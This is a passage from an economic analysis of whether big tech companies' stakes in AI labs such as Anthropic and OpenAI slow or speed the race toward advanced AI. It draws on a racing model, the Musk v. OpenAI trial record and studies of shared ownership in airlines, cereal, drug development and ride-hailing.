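The equity stake has the opposite effect, slowing the investor's own lab. Google's stake in Anthropic lowers Google's racing hurdle enough to delay its lab by about four months. Amazon's as-converted stake would delay Amazon's lab by perhaps six or seven months.

Gan's figures for danger allow a better comparison than the months alone, because the months apply to different labs. In his model, doubling a lab's compute has the same effect as doubling the share it spends on research, so his results for faster labs can also be used for a lab with more chips. The table assumes that three labs contribute equally to the danger: Google, Anthropic and a third lab whose pace doesn't change.

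| Anthropic's compute | Anthropic's arrival | Chance of catastrophe if Google keeps its pace | If Google slows by four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 18 months | 75% | 72% |
| 50% more | 15.8 months | 77% | 74% |
| Doubled | 14.4 months | 77–78% | 75% |

On these numbers, a deal that doubled Anthropic's compute would almost exactly cancel the benefit of Google's stake. A deal that added less compute would leave the world slightly safer than if Google had neither invested nor supplied chips.

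### How fragile the comparison is

The near-perfect balance is a coincidence of the numbers, and reasonable changes tip it either way.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so doubling the chips saves 3.6 months. The saving would be 5.0 months if research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, and 2.3 months if it rose with the fourth root. The delay on Google's side is just as uncertain. If Google's managers counted only half of the stake, the delay would be about two months.

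The calculation also assumes that Anthropic uses the extra chips the same way it uses its existing ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom, its finance chief said the deal was meant to serve a fast-growing customer base and keep Claude at the frontier. If all the new chips went to serving customers, the deal would bring the most advanced AI closer only through the revenue it earned.

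The result may also depend on how chips affect safety research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute a lab spends on safety, not the amount, so a lab with twice the chips learns no more about safety each month and has fewer months to learn it. If more chips also sped up safety research, the table would overstate the danger from the deal.

The table treats every lab as equally dangerous. If the danger comes mainly from whichever lab is ahead, and that lab is Anthropic, then its extra speed adds to the danger and delaying Google's models does little to reduce it. The deal would then make the race more dangerous even with the stake.

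In the model, arriving 3.6 months early would raise Anthropic's odds of winning against each level rival by about 31 percent. Rivals might also respond, either by speeding up to catch it or by slowing down because they had less chance of winning.

A deal could also give Anthropic chips that another lab would have used. Suppose Anthropic's extra 50 percent came from the third lab and halved that lab's compute. Anthropic would arrive after 15.8 months and the third lab after 22 months. The first arrival would be about two months earlier than before, but the average arrival would be later. Whether that is better or worse again depends on how much of the danger comes from the leader.

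The evidence for the two effects also differs. Anthropic has signed contracts for the chips and already uses many of them, while the delay at Google is a prediction based on a calculation about incentives. Nobody has shown that Google held back Gemini because it owned part of Anthropic.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

The deal speeds up the race only by the compute that Anthropic would otherwise have lacked.

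By late 2026, Anthropic could raise plenty of money from other investors. It sold 1,127 million shares to the public at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). By Mowshowitz's count, its operations also generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Anthropic could therefore manage without the $15 billion still available from Amazon, though the money would be useful.

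Compute is harder to replace than money, but the SpaceX contracts show that Anthropic could get compute from a company with no stake in it. The minimum in Google's contract is also only about 13 percent of Anthropic's total commitments. If capacity is roughly proportional to spending, losing that contract would have left Anthropic with about 13 percent less compute. The deal would therefore save Anthropic about 0.8 months, much less than the calculated four-month delay at Google.

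That estimate could be too low, because Google also provides the technology behind chips that Anthropic gets through other companies. It could be too high if Google would have rented Anthropic the same chips without owning shares in it. Cloud companies rent capacity to many customers in which they hold no stake, so a ban on the investment might not have stopped Google from supplying the chips.

The suppliers' support looks hardest to replace when developers need to borrow. Outside lenders financed about $35 billion of Google chips for Anthropic's use, but Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI needed Nvidia's support in Ohio for much the same reason. Lenders were willing to provide the money, but they wanted a stronger company to bear most of the risk. However, a supplier can guarantee a developer's debt without owning a stake in it, so the acceleration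 that a guarantee causes can't be attributed to cross-investment itself.

The early investments probably made more difference. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic was still spending about twice its revenue on compute, and it couldn't yet sell shares to the public. Other investors might have provided the money, but probably on worse terms or more slowly.

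The effect of any intervention depends on its timing, because Amazon's early investment has already sped up Anthropic, while any restraint the stake places on Amazon lasts only as long as Amazon keeps it. Forcing Amazon to sell now would remove that restraint and leave Anthropic with the chips, the contracts and the head start.

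## Testing the analysis on Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has had a financial interest in OpenAI since 2019, longer than Amazon or Google has had one in Anthropic. In October 2025 the two companies lifted a contractual limit on Microsoft's own AI research while Microsoft kept its stake, which is close to an experiment. If the stake had been the main thing holding Microsoft back, lifting the limit should have changed little.

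Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that it had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft. The defendants' witnesses had reason to present the partnership favourably, but the trial also made emails and contracts public.

### The terms from 2019 to 2026

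Microsoft first sold OpenAI discounted cloud services in the hope of some publicity, according to testimony by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). It then invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Each investment came with a technology agreement. Microsoft provided cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers, and received a licence to use and sell what OpenAI made with them.

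The licence became exclusive in 2020, starting with the language model GPT-3. OpenAI could still sell its own technology, so the exclusivity mainly shut out other cloud companies. OpenAI also had to rent all its computing capacity from Microsoft until January 2025. After that, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new capacity.

The early licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2019 contract defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That definition is hard to test, and a later agreement reportedly added a financial measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in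 profits for its earliest investors.

Microsoft's return on its investment was a capped share of OpenAI's profits. GeekWire reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the target return at $92 billion on $13 billion invested. The target would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in just under four years. Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue.

After OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, described below, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

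In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm, and Microsoft's capped profit share became ordinary ownership of about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft (2025) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models would run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply them. An independent panel would check any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

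Six months later the companies ended the exclusivity. Microsoft kept its licence, but OpenAI could now license its technology to others and sell all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

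### What Microsoft could and couldn't build

Before October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the amount of computing it could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Goldman and Kahn that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size (*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, 2025). The ban would have lasted until 2030, according to Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI*. Microsoft's own announcement supports this account by listing the freedom to pursue AGI among the changes.

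Nine days after announcing the new agreement that removed the limit, Microsoft launched a superintelligence team under Suleyman. He told Axios that he expected to wait "a good year or two" for frontier models (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). In the team's founding essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman rejected talk of a race to AGI and warned that less safe systems might develop faster. On the same day, he told Axios that he and his colleagues were "accelerationists", though not without limits.

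On 2 June 2026 the division announced seven models for reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription (Suleyman, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, 2026). The reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, is the most relevant to the race. It has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 35 billion of them at a time. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, human raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model.

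Those results don't put Microsoft at the frontier. Suleyman himself claimed, in Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, that Microsoft had matched the state of the art of "just a few months ago". He also said this had taken six months. That is fast for a new programme, although the team included researchers who had been at Microsoft since March 2024 and had already trained smaller models.

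The October agreement kept one limit on Microsoft. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The thresholds were well above the size of the leading systems of the time, so they would not have stopped Microsoft from catching up. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention the thresholds.

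### Contract, stake or no need to duplicate

Microsoft may not have built frontier models because the contract prevented it, because it owned a large part of OpenAI, or because it could already use OpenAI's models and saw no point in paying for its own. The dates help distinguish between these explanations.

| Period | Interest in OpenAI's profits | Contractual limit on Microsoft | Microsoft's own work |
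| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Capped profit share | No AGI research; cap on training compute | Smaller models |
| Early 2025 to October 2025 | Capped profit share | Same | Decides to build frontier models and renegotiates |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | About 27%, uncapped | Thresholds only if it uses OpenAI's technology | Forms the superintelligence team and builds larger clusters |
| June 2026 | About 25%, uncapped | No ban on AGI research | Releases seven models |

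Microsoft's stake is the weakest explanation for the change. Microsoft still owned about a quarter of OpenAI when it released its own models, and its percentage had fallen through dilution.

The new form of Microsoft's stake should also have made it more cautious. Suppose AGI would bring its developer $1 trillion in profits. Under the old terms, Microsoft could receive at most $92 billion of OpenAI's profits, before the annual increases. With 27 percent of the shares and no cap, it would have a claim on $270 billion. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to new technology under the old terms if OpenAI reached AGI, whereas the new licence included later models. Microsoft therefore had less to fear from an OpenAI victory after October 2025, but it still joined the race at that point.

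The stake may still have had an effect. In the earlier calculation with three level labs, a one-way stake of 27 percent lowers the holder's racing hurdle from 8.25 to about 5.7 percent a month and delays its lab by seven or eight months. Microsoft might have hired more people or bought more chips in 2026 if it had owned none of OpenAI, though nobody can observe what it would have done. But a stake of this size did not keep Microsoft out of the race.

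The main evidence that Microsoft simply saw no need to duplicate OpenAI's work is an interview Suleyman gave in April 2025. He said it was cheaper to stay "three or six months behind" the frontier, and that being first was very expensive and would cause unnecessary duplication (NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (2025)). But the contract barred him from doing much else at the time, and a company in negotiations has little reason to complain publicly about the terms. He also called long-term self-sufficiency "absolutely mission-critical" in the same interview.

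Suleyman later gave a different chronology. He said in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job* that Microsoft had decided in early 2025 to build frontier models, and that the decision shaped the contract it signed that October. If so, the limit held Microsoft back for several months before the new contract, and without that contract it could have done so until 2030. The evidence doesn't show whether the limit also held Microsoft back in earlier years, when the company might not have built a frontier model even if OpenAI had allowed it.

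Microsoft had worried about depending on OpenAI for some time before it acted. GeekWire reported that in April 2022, as the company prepared the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote to colleagues that he did not want OpenAI to do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with much of the profit. Suleyman told Decoder that tension grew as OpenAI moved into consumer products, sales to businesses, data centres and chips. He argued that Microsoft could not depend indefinitely on another company for what he expected to be the most valuable technology ever made.

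A chip shortage had also held Microsoft back. Nadella testified that it could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted computing power from its own AI teams. That slowed Microsoft and sped up OpenAI without changing what either company wanted. The shortage has since eased. 陆 reports that Microsoft expected capital spending of $175 billion in 2026 and has typically spent about two thirds of this on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. At that rate, the equipment would come to around $117 billion, although much of it serves customers, including OpenAI.

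Of the three explanations, the contract has the best evidence, at least for 2025. Its limit on Microsoft also did more than a stake would be expected to do, since it ruled out a kind of research altogether. But the limit lasted only until OpenAI wanted something else more. In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its restructuring, and the same agreement lifted the limit. In Gan's model an extra competitor raises every lab's hurdle, so the end of the limit may also have made other labs race harder.

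### What Microsoft's money did for OpenAI

OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that they needed far more computing power. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, testified that after their system beat a leading human player at a video game, they realised further progress would take "a big computer". They discussed for-profit structures that could pay for one but couldn't agree on who would control them, and Musk left the board in early 2018. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

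The size of the acceleration depends on who else would have funded OpenAI. Nadella told the court that nobody else had been willing to take the risk. A defendant has an interest in saying this, but it is also plausible. OpenAI in 2019 was a research lab controlled by a nonprofit, with capped returns for investors and no popular product. Another backer might have appeared a year or two later, or offered less, but a lab that needed a supercomputer would have had trouble waiting.

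Microsoft's $3 billion from 2019 and 2021 probably sped OpenAI up more than the $10 billion that followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, before the largest investment, so only the earlier money and the supercomputers built by then could have contributed to that release. When the $10 billion arrived, OpenAI had a famous product and could have attracted other investors, much as Anthropic can now.

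ChatGPT's success also pushed other companies to move faster. If Microsoft's support brought ChatGPT forward by a year, it may have brought forward some of the spending at Google, Amazon and Meta too. An estimate that counts only OpenAI's releases would miss this effect. But the estimate shouldn't attribute all of the earlier spending to Microsoft, because those companies already had large AI research groups and might have released something like ChatGPT themselves.

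Microsoft's exclusive supply of compute eventually constrained OpenAI, which could grow only as fast as Microsoft built data centres. Techyes (2026) reported that the limits on compute led to disputes between the companies. OpenAI announced a large data-centre project with Oracle in January 2025, arranged to use Google's cloud that summer, and said in February 2026 that it planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Foley writes that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. The partnership therefore probably sped OpenAI up in its early years and slowed it down later, without Microsoft needing to ask for a slower pace.

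### Whether Microsoft slowed a release

Microsoft had some formal means of influencing OpenAI's products. It could take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold the technology, and it could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. The agreements provided for that number to grow to one for every ten OpenAI employees. Nadella maintained that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

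Piedmont Exedra's account of his testimony doesn't mention Microsoft delaying any release. This is weak evidence that Microsoft never did, because the lawyers were arguing about money, control and a charitable mission. A lawyer for Musk would have gained little by showing that Microsoft had once made OpenAI more careful.

Microsoft's commercial interests mostly favoured fast releases. It earned money when OpenAI's customers used its cloud, and it received a share of OpenAI's revenue, which *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports as 20 percent. It also put OpenAI's models into its own products. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, for example, Microsoft added a similar feature to its Copilot assistant within weeks.

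The requirement that OpenAI's products appear first on Microsoft's cloud could still delay a product if Microsoft isn't ready in time. The April 2026 agreement reduces that risk by making an exception for cases where Microsoft can't support a product and chooses not to.

Microsoft's clearest intervention kept OpenAI's existing leadership in place. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors relied partly on a report by Sutskever that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only afterwards. By the next day its lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff, and Microsoft offered jobs to all of them.

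Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" because it made the employees' threats to leave more credible (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The board reinstated Altman within days. Sutskever said he had changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

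Nadella then gave his views on possible new directors. He opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined the board. He testified that OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. He also said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

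The episode is better evidence about an investor's influence than about whether an investor can defeat an attempt to slow down. The directors complained mainly about Altman's honesty, and nobody knows what pace a successor would have chosen. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued much the same work there. Microsoft's profit share gave it a reason to intervene, and it was able to do so because it had the money and computing to employ OpenAI's entire staff, so a limit on its votes would have made no difference.

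### Google and Amazon after they invested

Google and Amazon both kept building their own models after they invested in Anthropic. Google first invested in 2023 and released its first Gemini models that December. Gemini 2 followed a year later, and Gemini 3 in November 2025. Amazon already had its Titan models when it first invested in September 2023. It introduced the more capable Nova models in December 2024, less than two weeks after committing another $4 billion to Anthropic.

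Amazon has not announced any plan to stop developing its own models. 陆 reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in the summer of 2026 that no single model would dominate and that the company would keep developing its own, partly to control costs. At the time, Amazon's gains on Anthropic were already adding tens of billions of dollars to its profits.

These dates rule out the idea that an investor gives up developing its own models, but they can't show whether Gemini or Nova would have been released sooner without the investments. A company can also keep to its release schedule while giving its next model fewer chips, which would make the model weaker.

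Capital spending is no better as a test. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026, mostly on its cloud business and generative AI. Some of that money pays for Nova, but much of it buys capacity that Amazon rents to Anthropic, OpenAI and other customers. Amazon's spending could therefore rise while its own model team received less. The problem is more extreme for Microsoft, since by Foley's figures OpenAI accounted for 45 percent, or about $281 billion, of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026.

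Reverse causation is also a problem. A company that fears falling behind in AI may both invest in a leading lab and spend more on its own models. Its stake and its spending would then rise together even if the stake restrained the company somewhat. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. Google has a smaller percentage of Anthropic than Amazon's as-converted share, and it has stronger models of its own. This is consistent with larger stakes causing more restraint, but Google also led much of AI research long before Anthropic existed, and a company with weak models has more reason to buy a large share of another developer.

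Internal budget records would be much more informative than any of these totals, particularly if they showed managers refusing chips to their own model team because they thought its success would reduce the value of the stake. The "double-spend" meeting in the FTC documents comes closest to this, but those executives could also have avoided paying twice through a licence without shares.

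## Comparing other industries with cross-shareholdings

Economists have studied shared ownership in airlines, breakfast cereals, drug development and many other industries, which offer far more companies and years of data than AI does. Most of this research concerns common ownership by investment funds, and much of it measures prices. A smaller group of studies covers companies that bought stakes in their rivals, or measures effects on research instead of prices. These studies are more useful for judging how cross-investment might affect a race between AI developers.

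### Airline fares

The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), treats each US domestic air route as a separate market. It tracks fares from 2001 to 2014 as the airlines on each route gained or lost common shareholders.

To measure the overlap on each route, Azar and colleagues added a term for shared ownership to the usual measure of concentration. The usual measure adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a route split evenly between two airlines scores 5,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. If each of the two airlines valued a dollar of the other's profit at 20 cents, the new term would add 1,000. If the airlines had identical owners, it would add 5,000, and the route would score the same as a monopoly. On real routes, shared ownership added more than ten times the increase that American authorities presumed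 likely to enhance market power in a merger.

A 2017 working paper estimated that fares on the average airline route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been if the competing airlines had separate owners. Passenger numbers fell where shared ownership rose, which is evidence against the idea that funds had simply bought into airlines with growing demand. The paper also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, because it increased the overlap in ownership on some routes more than others for reasons that had little to do with air travel. This test suggested that shared ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 percent in total, and that the purchase itself raised them by about half a percent.

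Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, objected that the overlap term depends on market shares as well as on owners, and that market shares and fares can move together for many reasons. To separate the effect of owners from that of market shares, they first kept the real market shares and replaced the real owners with invented ones. The link between the overlap term and fares remained large. When they kept the real owners and invented the market shares, the link disappeared.

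Azar, Schmalz and Tecu responded in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*, showing that a test meant to hold market shares fixed had not done so, because observations enter and leave the data in a way that links the invented figures to the real shares.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat bankruptcy. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters in the data. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker link between common ownership and fares when they assumed that shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, replied that the link gets stronger if the bankrupt periods are left out. Leaving them out seems safer, since creditors take control in a bankruptcy and some of them may be the same funds that hold airline shares. But Tecu is defending her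 own paper, and the dispute over market shares remains.

A later study of the airline data, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025), may be more relevant to AI. It found that fares were higher where airlines shared owners with each other and lower where they shared owners with companies in other industries. An investor with shares across the whole economy gains when airlines expand, because companies in other industries benefit. Overall, the holdings of the three largest index-fund managers were associated with lower fares.

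An index fund that owns Anthropic also owns thousands of companies that could use Claude. It may want better models sooner even if the labs earn less from them. Amazon and Google are in a similar position on a smaller scale, because they rent out chips and use AI throughout their own businesses. The weight λ on a rival lab's profit does not capture these other interests.

### Breakfast cereal

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, studied cereal markups without using the overlap term. They used supermarket sales from six American cities between 2007 and 2016 to estimate how shoppers switch between cereals. They then calculated the markup each company would charge if it maximized only its own profit, and if it also took account of its shareholders' stakes in its rivals.

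Subtracting an assumed markup from the shelf price gives an implied production cost, which can be used to test the assumption. For example, the price of rice shouldn't affect the cost of making corn flakes, so if the implied cost of corn flakes moves with the price of rice, the assumed markup is probably wrong.

If General Mills had acted in its shareholders' interests, it would have valued a dollar of profit at Quaker Oats or Post at 60 to 80 cents of its own. Kellogg's, whose largest owner was a charitable foundation, would have valued its rivals' profits at only 8 to 20 cents on the dollar. If all the companies had acted this way, cereal prices would have been 5.4 percent higher, compared with 3.3 percent higher after a merger of General Mills and Kellogg's.

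The prices were much more consistent with companies caring only about their own profits. Backus and colleagues also ruled out managers acting on 30 percent or more of the shareholders' incentive. Below that level, the prices predicted by the two theories are too similar for the test to distinguish. But the result depends on the statistical method. When the economists used simpler, linear versions of the test, different sets of evidence gave conflicting results. They also had to assume that manufacturers set shop prices.

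The 30 percent limit gives a cautious figure for AI. If Google's managers acted on 30 percent of its 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic, λ would be 0.04. Google's racing hurdle in the earlier calculation would then be 7.8 percent a month, compared with 6.8 percent if they acted on the full stake and 8.25 percent with no stake. Google's managers probably give the stake more weight than 30 percent, because Google owns the shares directly and reports the gains as its own, while the managers of General Mills had to guess what a scattered group of funds wanted.

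### Companies that buy into a rival

Evidence on cross-investment itself is scarcer. *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions* (Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2022) reviews the few earlier studies. In one, Nain and Wang examined 774 purchases of minority stakes in competing American manufacturers, announced between 1980 and 2010. After the purchases, prices rose by about 2 percent and profit margins by 0.7 percent. Nain and Wang allowed for other possible causes, but companies choose when to buy into a rival and may do so when they already expect prices to rise.

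The case most like Amazon's is Gillette's 1990 purchase of 22.9 percent of Wilkinson Sword, a rival razor blade maker. The shares carried no votes. Brito, Ribeiro and Vasconcelos estimated that the purchase had a negligible effect on prices, but that Wilkinson Sword's prices would have risen by 2.1 to 2.7 percent if the shares had carried votes.

Gillette's stake was almost the same size as Amazon's as-converted stake in Anthropic, which also carries no votes. If the estimate is right, most of the risk to customers would have come from Gillette influencing Wilkinson Sword, and little from Gillette competing less hard against it. In AI, that would mean Amazon's stake does little to make it compete less hard with Nova. But this is one estimate, for a product whose maker can change its price in a week. A company committing billions of dollars to a training run might think harder about how the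 run would affect its other investments.

### Stakes that hold a cartel together

Heim and colleagues studied whether companies buy stakes in rivals to protect a cartel agreement. Many countries have introduced leniency programmes, under which the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. These programmes make cartels less stable because each member fears that another will confess first. If companies use stakes to hold cartels together, they should buy more stakes in rivals when a country introduces a programme.

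The study covered purchases of minority stakes in 63 countries between 1990 and 2013, during which 54 of the countries introduced a leniency programme. In the year of introduction, the number of new stakes in domestic competitors rose by 41 percent and their total value by 105 percent. Purchases of stakes in foreign companies, or in companies in other lines of business, did not change significantly. The increase appeared only in countries that enforced competition law effectively, where cartels risked punishment.

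Owning a stake in a rival gives a company less reason to confess, because it would share the harm to the rival. If a confession would cost the rival $100 million, a company that owns 20 percent of the rival would bear $20 million of the loss. The rival can then worry less about being betrayed, so it has less reason to confess first.

The evidence is indirect because Heim and colleagues did not know which buyers belonged to cartels. Also, 15 of the countries changed their competition or merger laws in the same year. The results held up when they allowed for those reforms, and again when they assigned the programmes to random years. The clearest increase was in stakes of 10 to 25 percent, which are large enough to matter but rarely attract an investigation. Purchases below 10 percent rose by a similar proportion, though the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of, so stakes below 10 percent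 can't be assumed harmless.

If labs agreed to slow down, a stake could reassure the partly owned company in the same way, but not the owner. Amazon's stake in Anthropic could help Anthropic trust Amazon a little more, but it would give Amazon no extra reason to trust Anthropic, which owns no part of Amazon. The stakes in this study also supported agreements that the companies had already made or wanted to make, so they aren't evidence that a stake produces restraint without an agreement.

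Some investors have obtained an agreement to limit competition along with their shares. In the 1920s the chemical companies du Pont and Nobel bought minority stakes in DAG, a German explosives maker that had been winning their customers. Nobel's chairman wrote that the money secured "a closer and more binding community of interests" than other forms of cooperation. DAG agreed to stay out of Nobel's British markets for five years. This agreement limited competition more than the shares could have alone, much as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted Microsoft's research more than its stake did. However, DAG's agreement restricted the company that received the investment, while Microsoft's restricted the investor.

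### Drug start-ups with the same investor

Drug development resembles an AI race more than air travel does. Several companies may pursue similar drugs, each step is expensive, and a company that falls behind has to decide whether to continue.

Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied individual projects at drug start-ups and the venture capital funds that had invested in them. According to Gaskell, their data covered more than 1,000 projects in the first phase of human trials, at nearly 500 start-ups. An early draft of the paper reported that 39 percent of start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor.

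The economists looked at what a start-up did after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two shared an investor, the lagging start-up was less likely to advance its project and less likely to receive more venture funding. The investors didn't always abandon the lagging start-up, and could move it to a project that did not overlap with the leader's, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

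Investors seem to have had two reasons for doing this. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which suggests they wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where the technologies were more alike and there was already less competition, which suggests they wanted to protect the surviving drug from a rival. In the early draft, the effect was limited to markets with few competitors and to funds with larger stakes.

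These investors chose which start-ups to fund. A fund that knows a disease well may invest in several companies working on it, and may also be quicker to spot a failing project. Some of the lagging projects might therefore have been worth stopping regardless of who owned them.

Li and colleagues found the strongest effects where research is expensive, technology is similar and competitors are few, and frontier AI meets all three conditions. Amazon also has more power over Nova than a venture fund has over a start-up, since it sets Nova's whole budget. This evidence suggests that Amazon would cut back Nova if Claude pulled further ahead. However, Microsoft did the opposite in 2025, when it was behind OpenAI and owned a large part of it. One likely reason is that a drug start-up can switch to another disease, whereas Microsoft did not want to depend on OpenAI for general-purpose AI.

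Dropping a lagging project doesn't necessarily slow the leader. Li and colleagues concluded that shared investors made innovation more efficient, measured by the number of approved drugs per dollar of venture funding. That efficiency is mostly good for patients, but in an AI race it could mean fewer labs and a faster leader, particularly if the investor moved the laggard's money and chips to the leading lab.

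The order of the investments can also matter. Leccese found that start-ups raised more money when their investor had already backed another company in the same business. The company backed first tended to lose out, unless both investments came in the same year. Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023 and in OpenAI in 2026, so if this pattern held, OpenAI would gain and Anthropic would suffer. Anthropic is unlikely to suffer much now that it can sell shares to the public, but a smaller lab in the same position might.

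### When shared owners pay for more research

Shared owners can also increase research, because they profit when a rival copies a good idea. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, measured both the resources put into innovation and its results, such as patents, at American corporations across many industries. The link between shared ownership and innovation was weaker among companies that sold similar products and stronger among companies that used similar technology.

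A company's research can help a rival that copies its ideas, but it also takes customers from that rival. In Antón and colleagues' theory, shared ownership increases research when the copied ideas are worth enough to the rival compared with the lost customers, and reduces it otherwise.

Suppose a project would cost a lab 9 and earn it 10. The project would also take customers worth 30 from a competitor but leak ideas worth 20 to it, leaving the competitor 10 worse off. If the lab owned 20 percent of the competitor, it would bear 2 of that loss, so its return would fall to 8 and it would drop the project. If the lost customers were worth 20 and the leaked ideas 30, the lab would instead gain 2 through its stake, and its return would rise to 12.

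The evidence for causation is weaker than the evidence for correlation. Antón and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the changes in ownership that resulted from BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors. One version of the paper reports that the results persist, while another reports that only some of them do.

Frontier labs are close in both senses, since they sell to the same customers and build on similar methods. The two effects therefore work against each other, and the study can't provide a general answer for AI. Based on its findings, a stake is more likely to restrain the shareholder's research if the lab keeps its methods secret and competes for the shareholder's customers, and more likely to encourage it if the companies share engineers or license each other's technology. Partnerships between labs and cloud companies have often included such sharing.

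### Uber's exits from China and Southeast Asia

Ride-hailing offers the clearest examples of a company ending an expensive contest by taking a stake in its rival. By 2016 Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China, where it and its local competitor Didi were both paying heavy subsidies to attract drivers and passengers. That August, Uber gave Didi its Chinese business in exchange for shares carrying 17.7 percent of the combined company's economic benefits but only 5.89 percent of the votes. Didi also invested $1 billion in Uber.

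Uber made a similar deal in March 2018, selling its Southeast Asian business to Grab for 27.5 percent of the company and a board seat. The Japanese group SoftBank had a large stake in Grab and had bought about 15 percent of Uber that January. A SoftBank executive had publicly urged Uber to concentrate on other parts of the world, so common ownership may have helped bring about the deal.

The shares made leaving the market attractive. Suppose a laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning a market worth 100, and each company must spend another 10 to keep competing. Staying is worth an average of 10 to the laggard and 70 to the leader. If the laggard leaves in return for a 17.7 percent stake in the leader, it gets 17.7 and the leader keeps 82.3. Both do better because together they save the 20 they would have spent competing.

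Singapore's competition commission found that fares, after discounts, rose by 10 to 15 percent following Uber's deal with Grab. It also concluded that Uber would not have left Singapore so soon without the deal. The increase is larger than most of the estimates for airlines, but the deal also removed a competitor, so the increase is weak evidence of how the shares alone would have affected fares.

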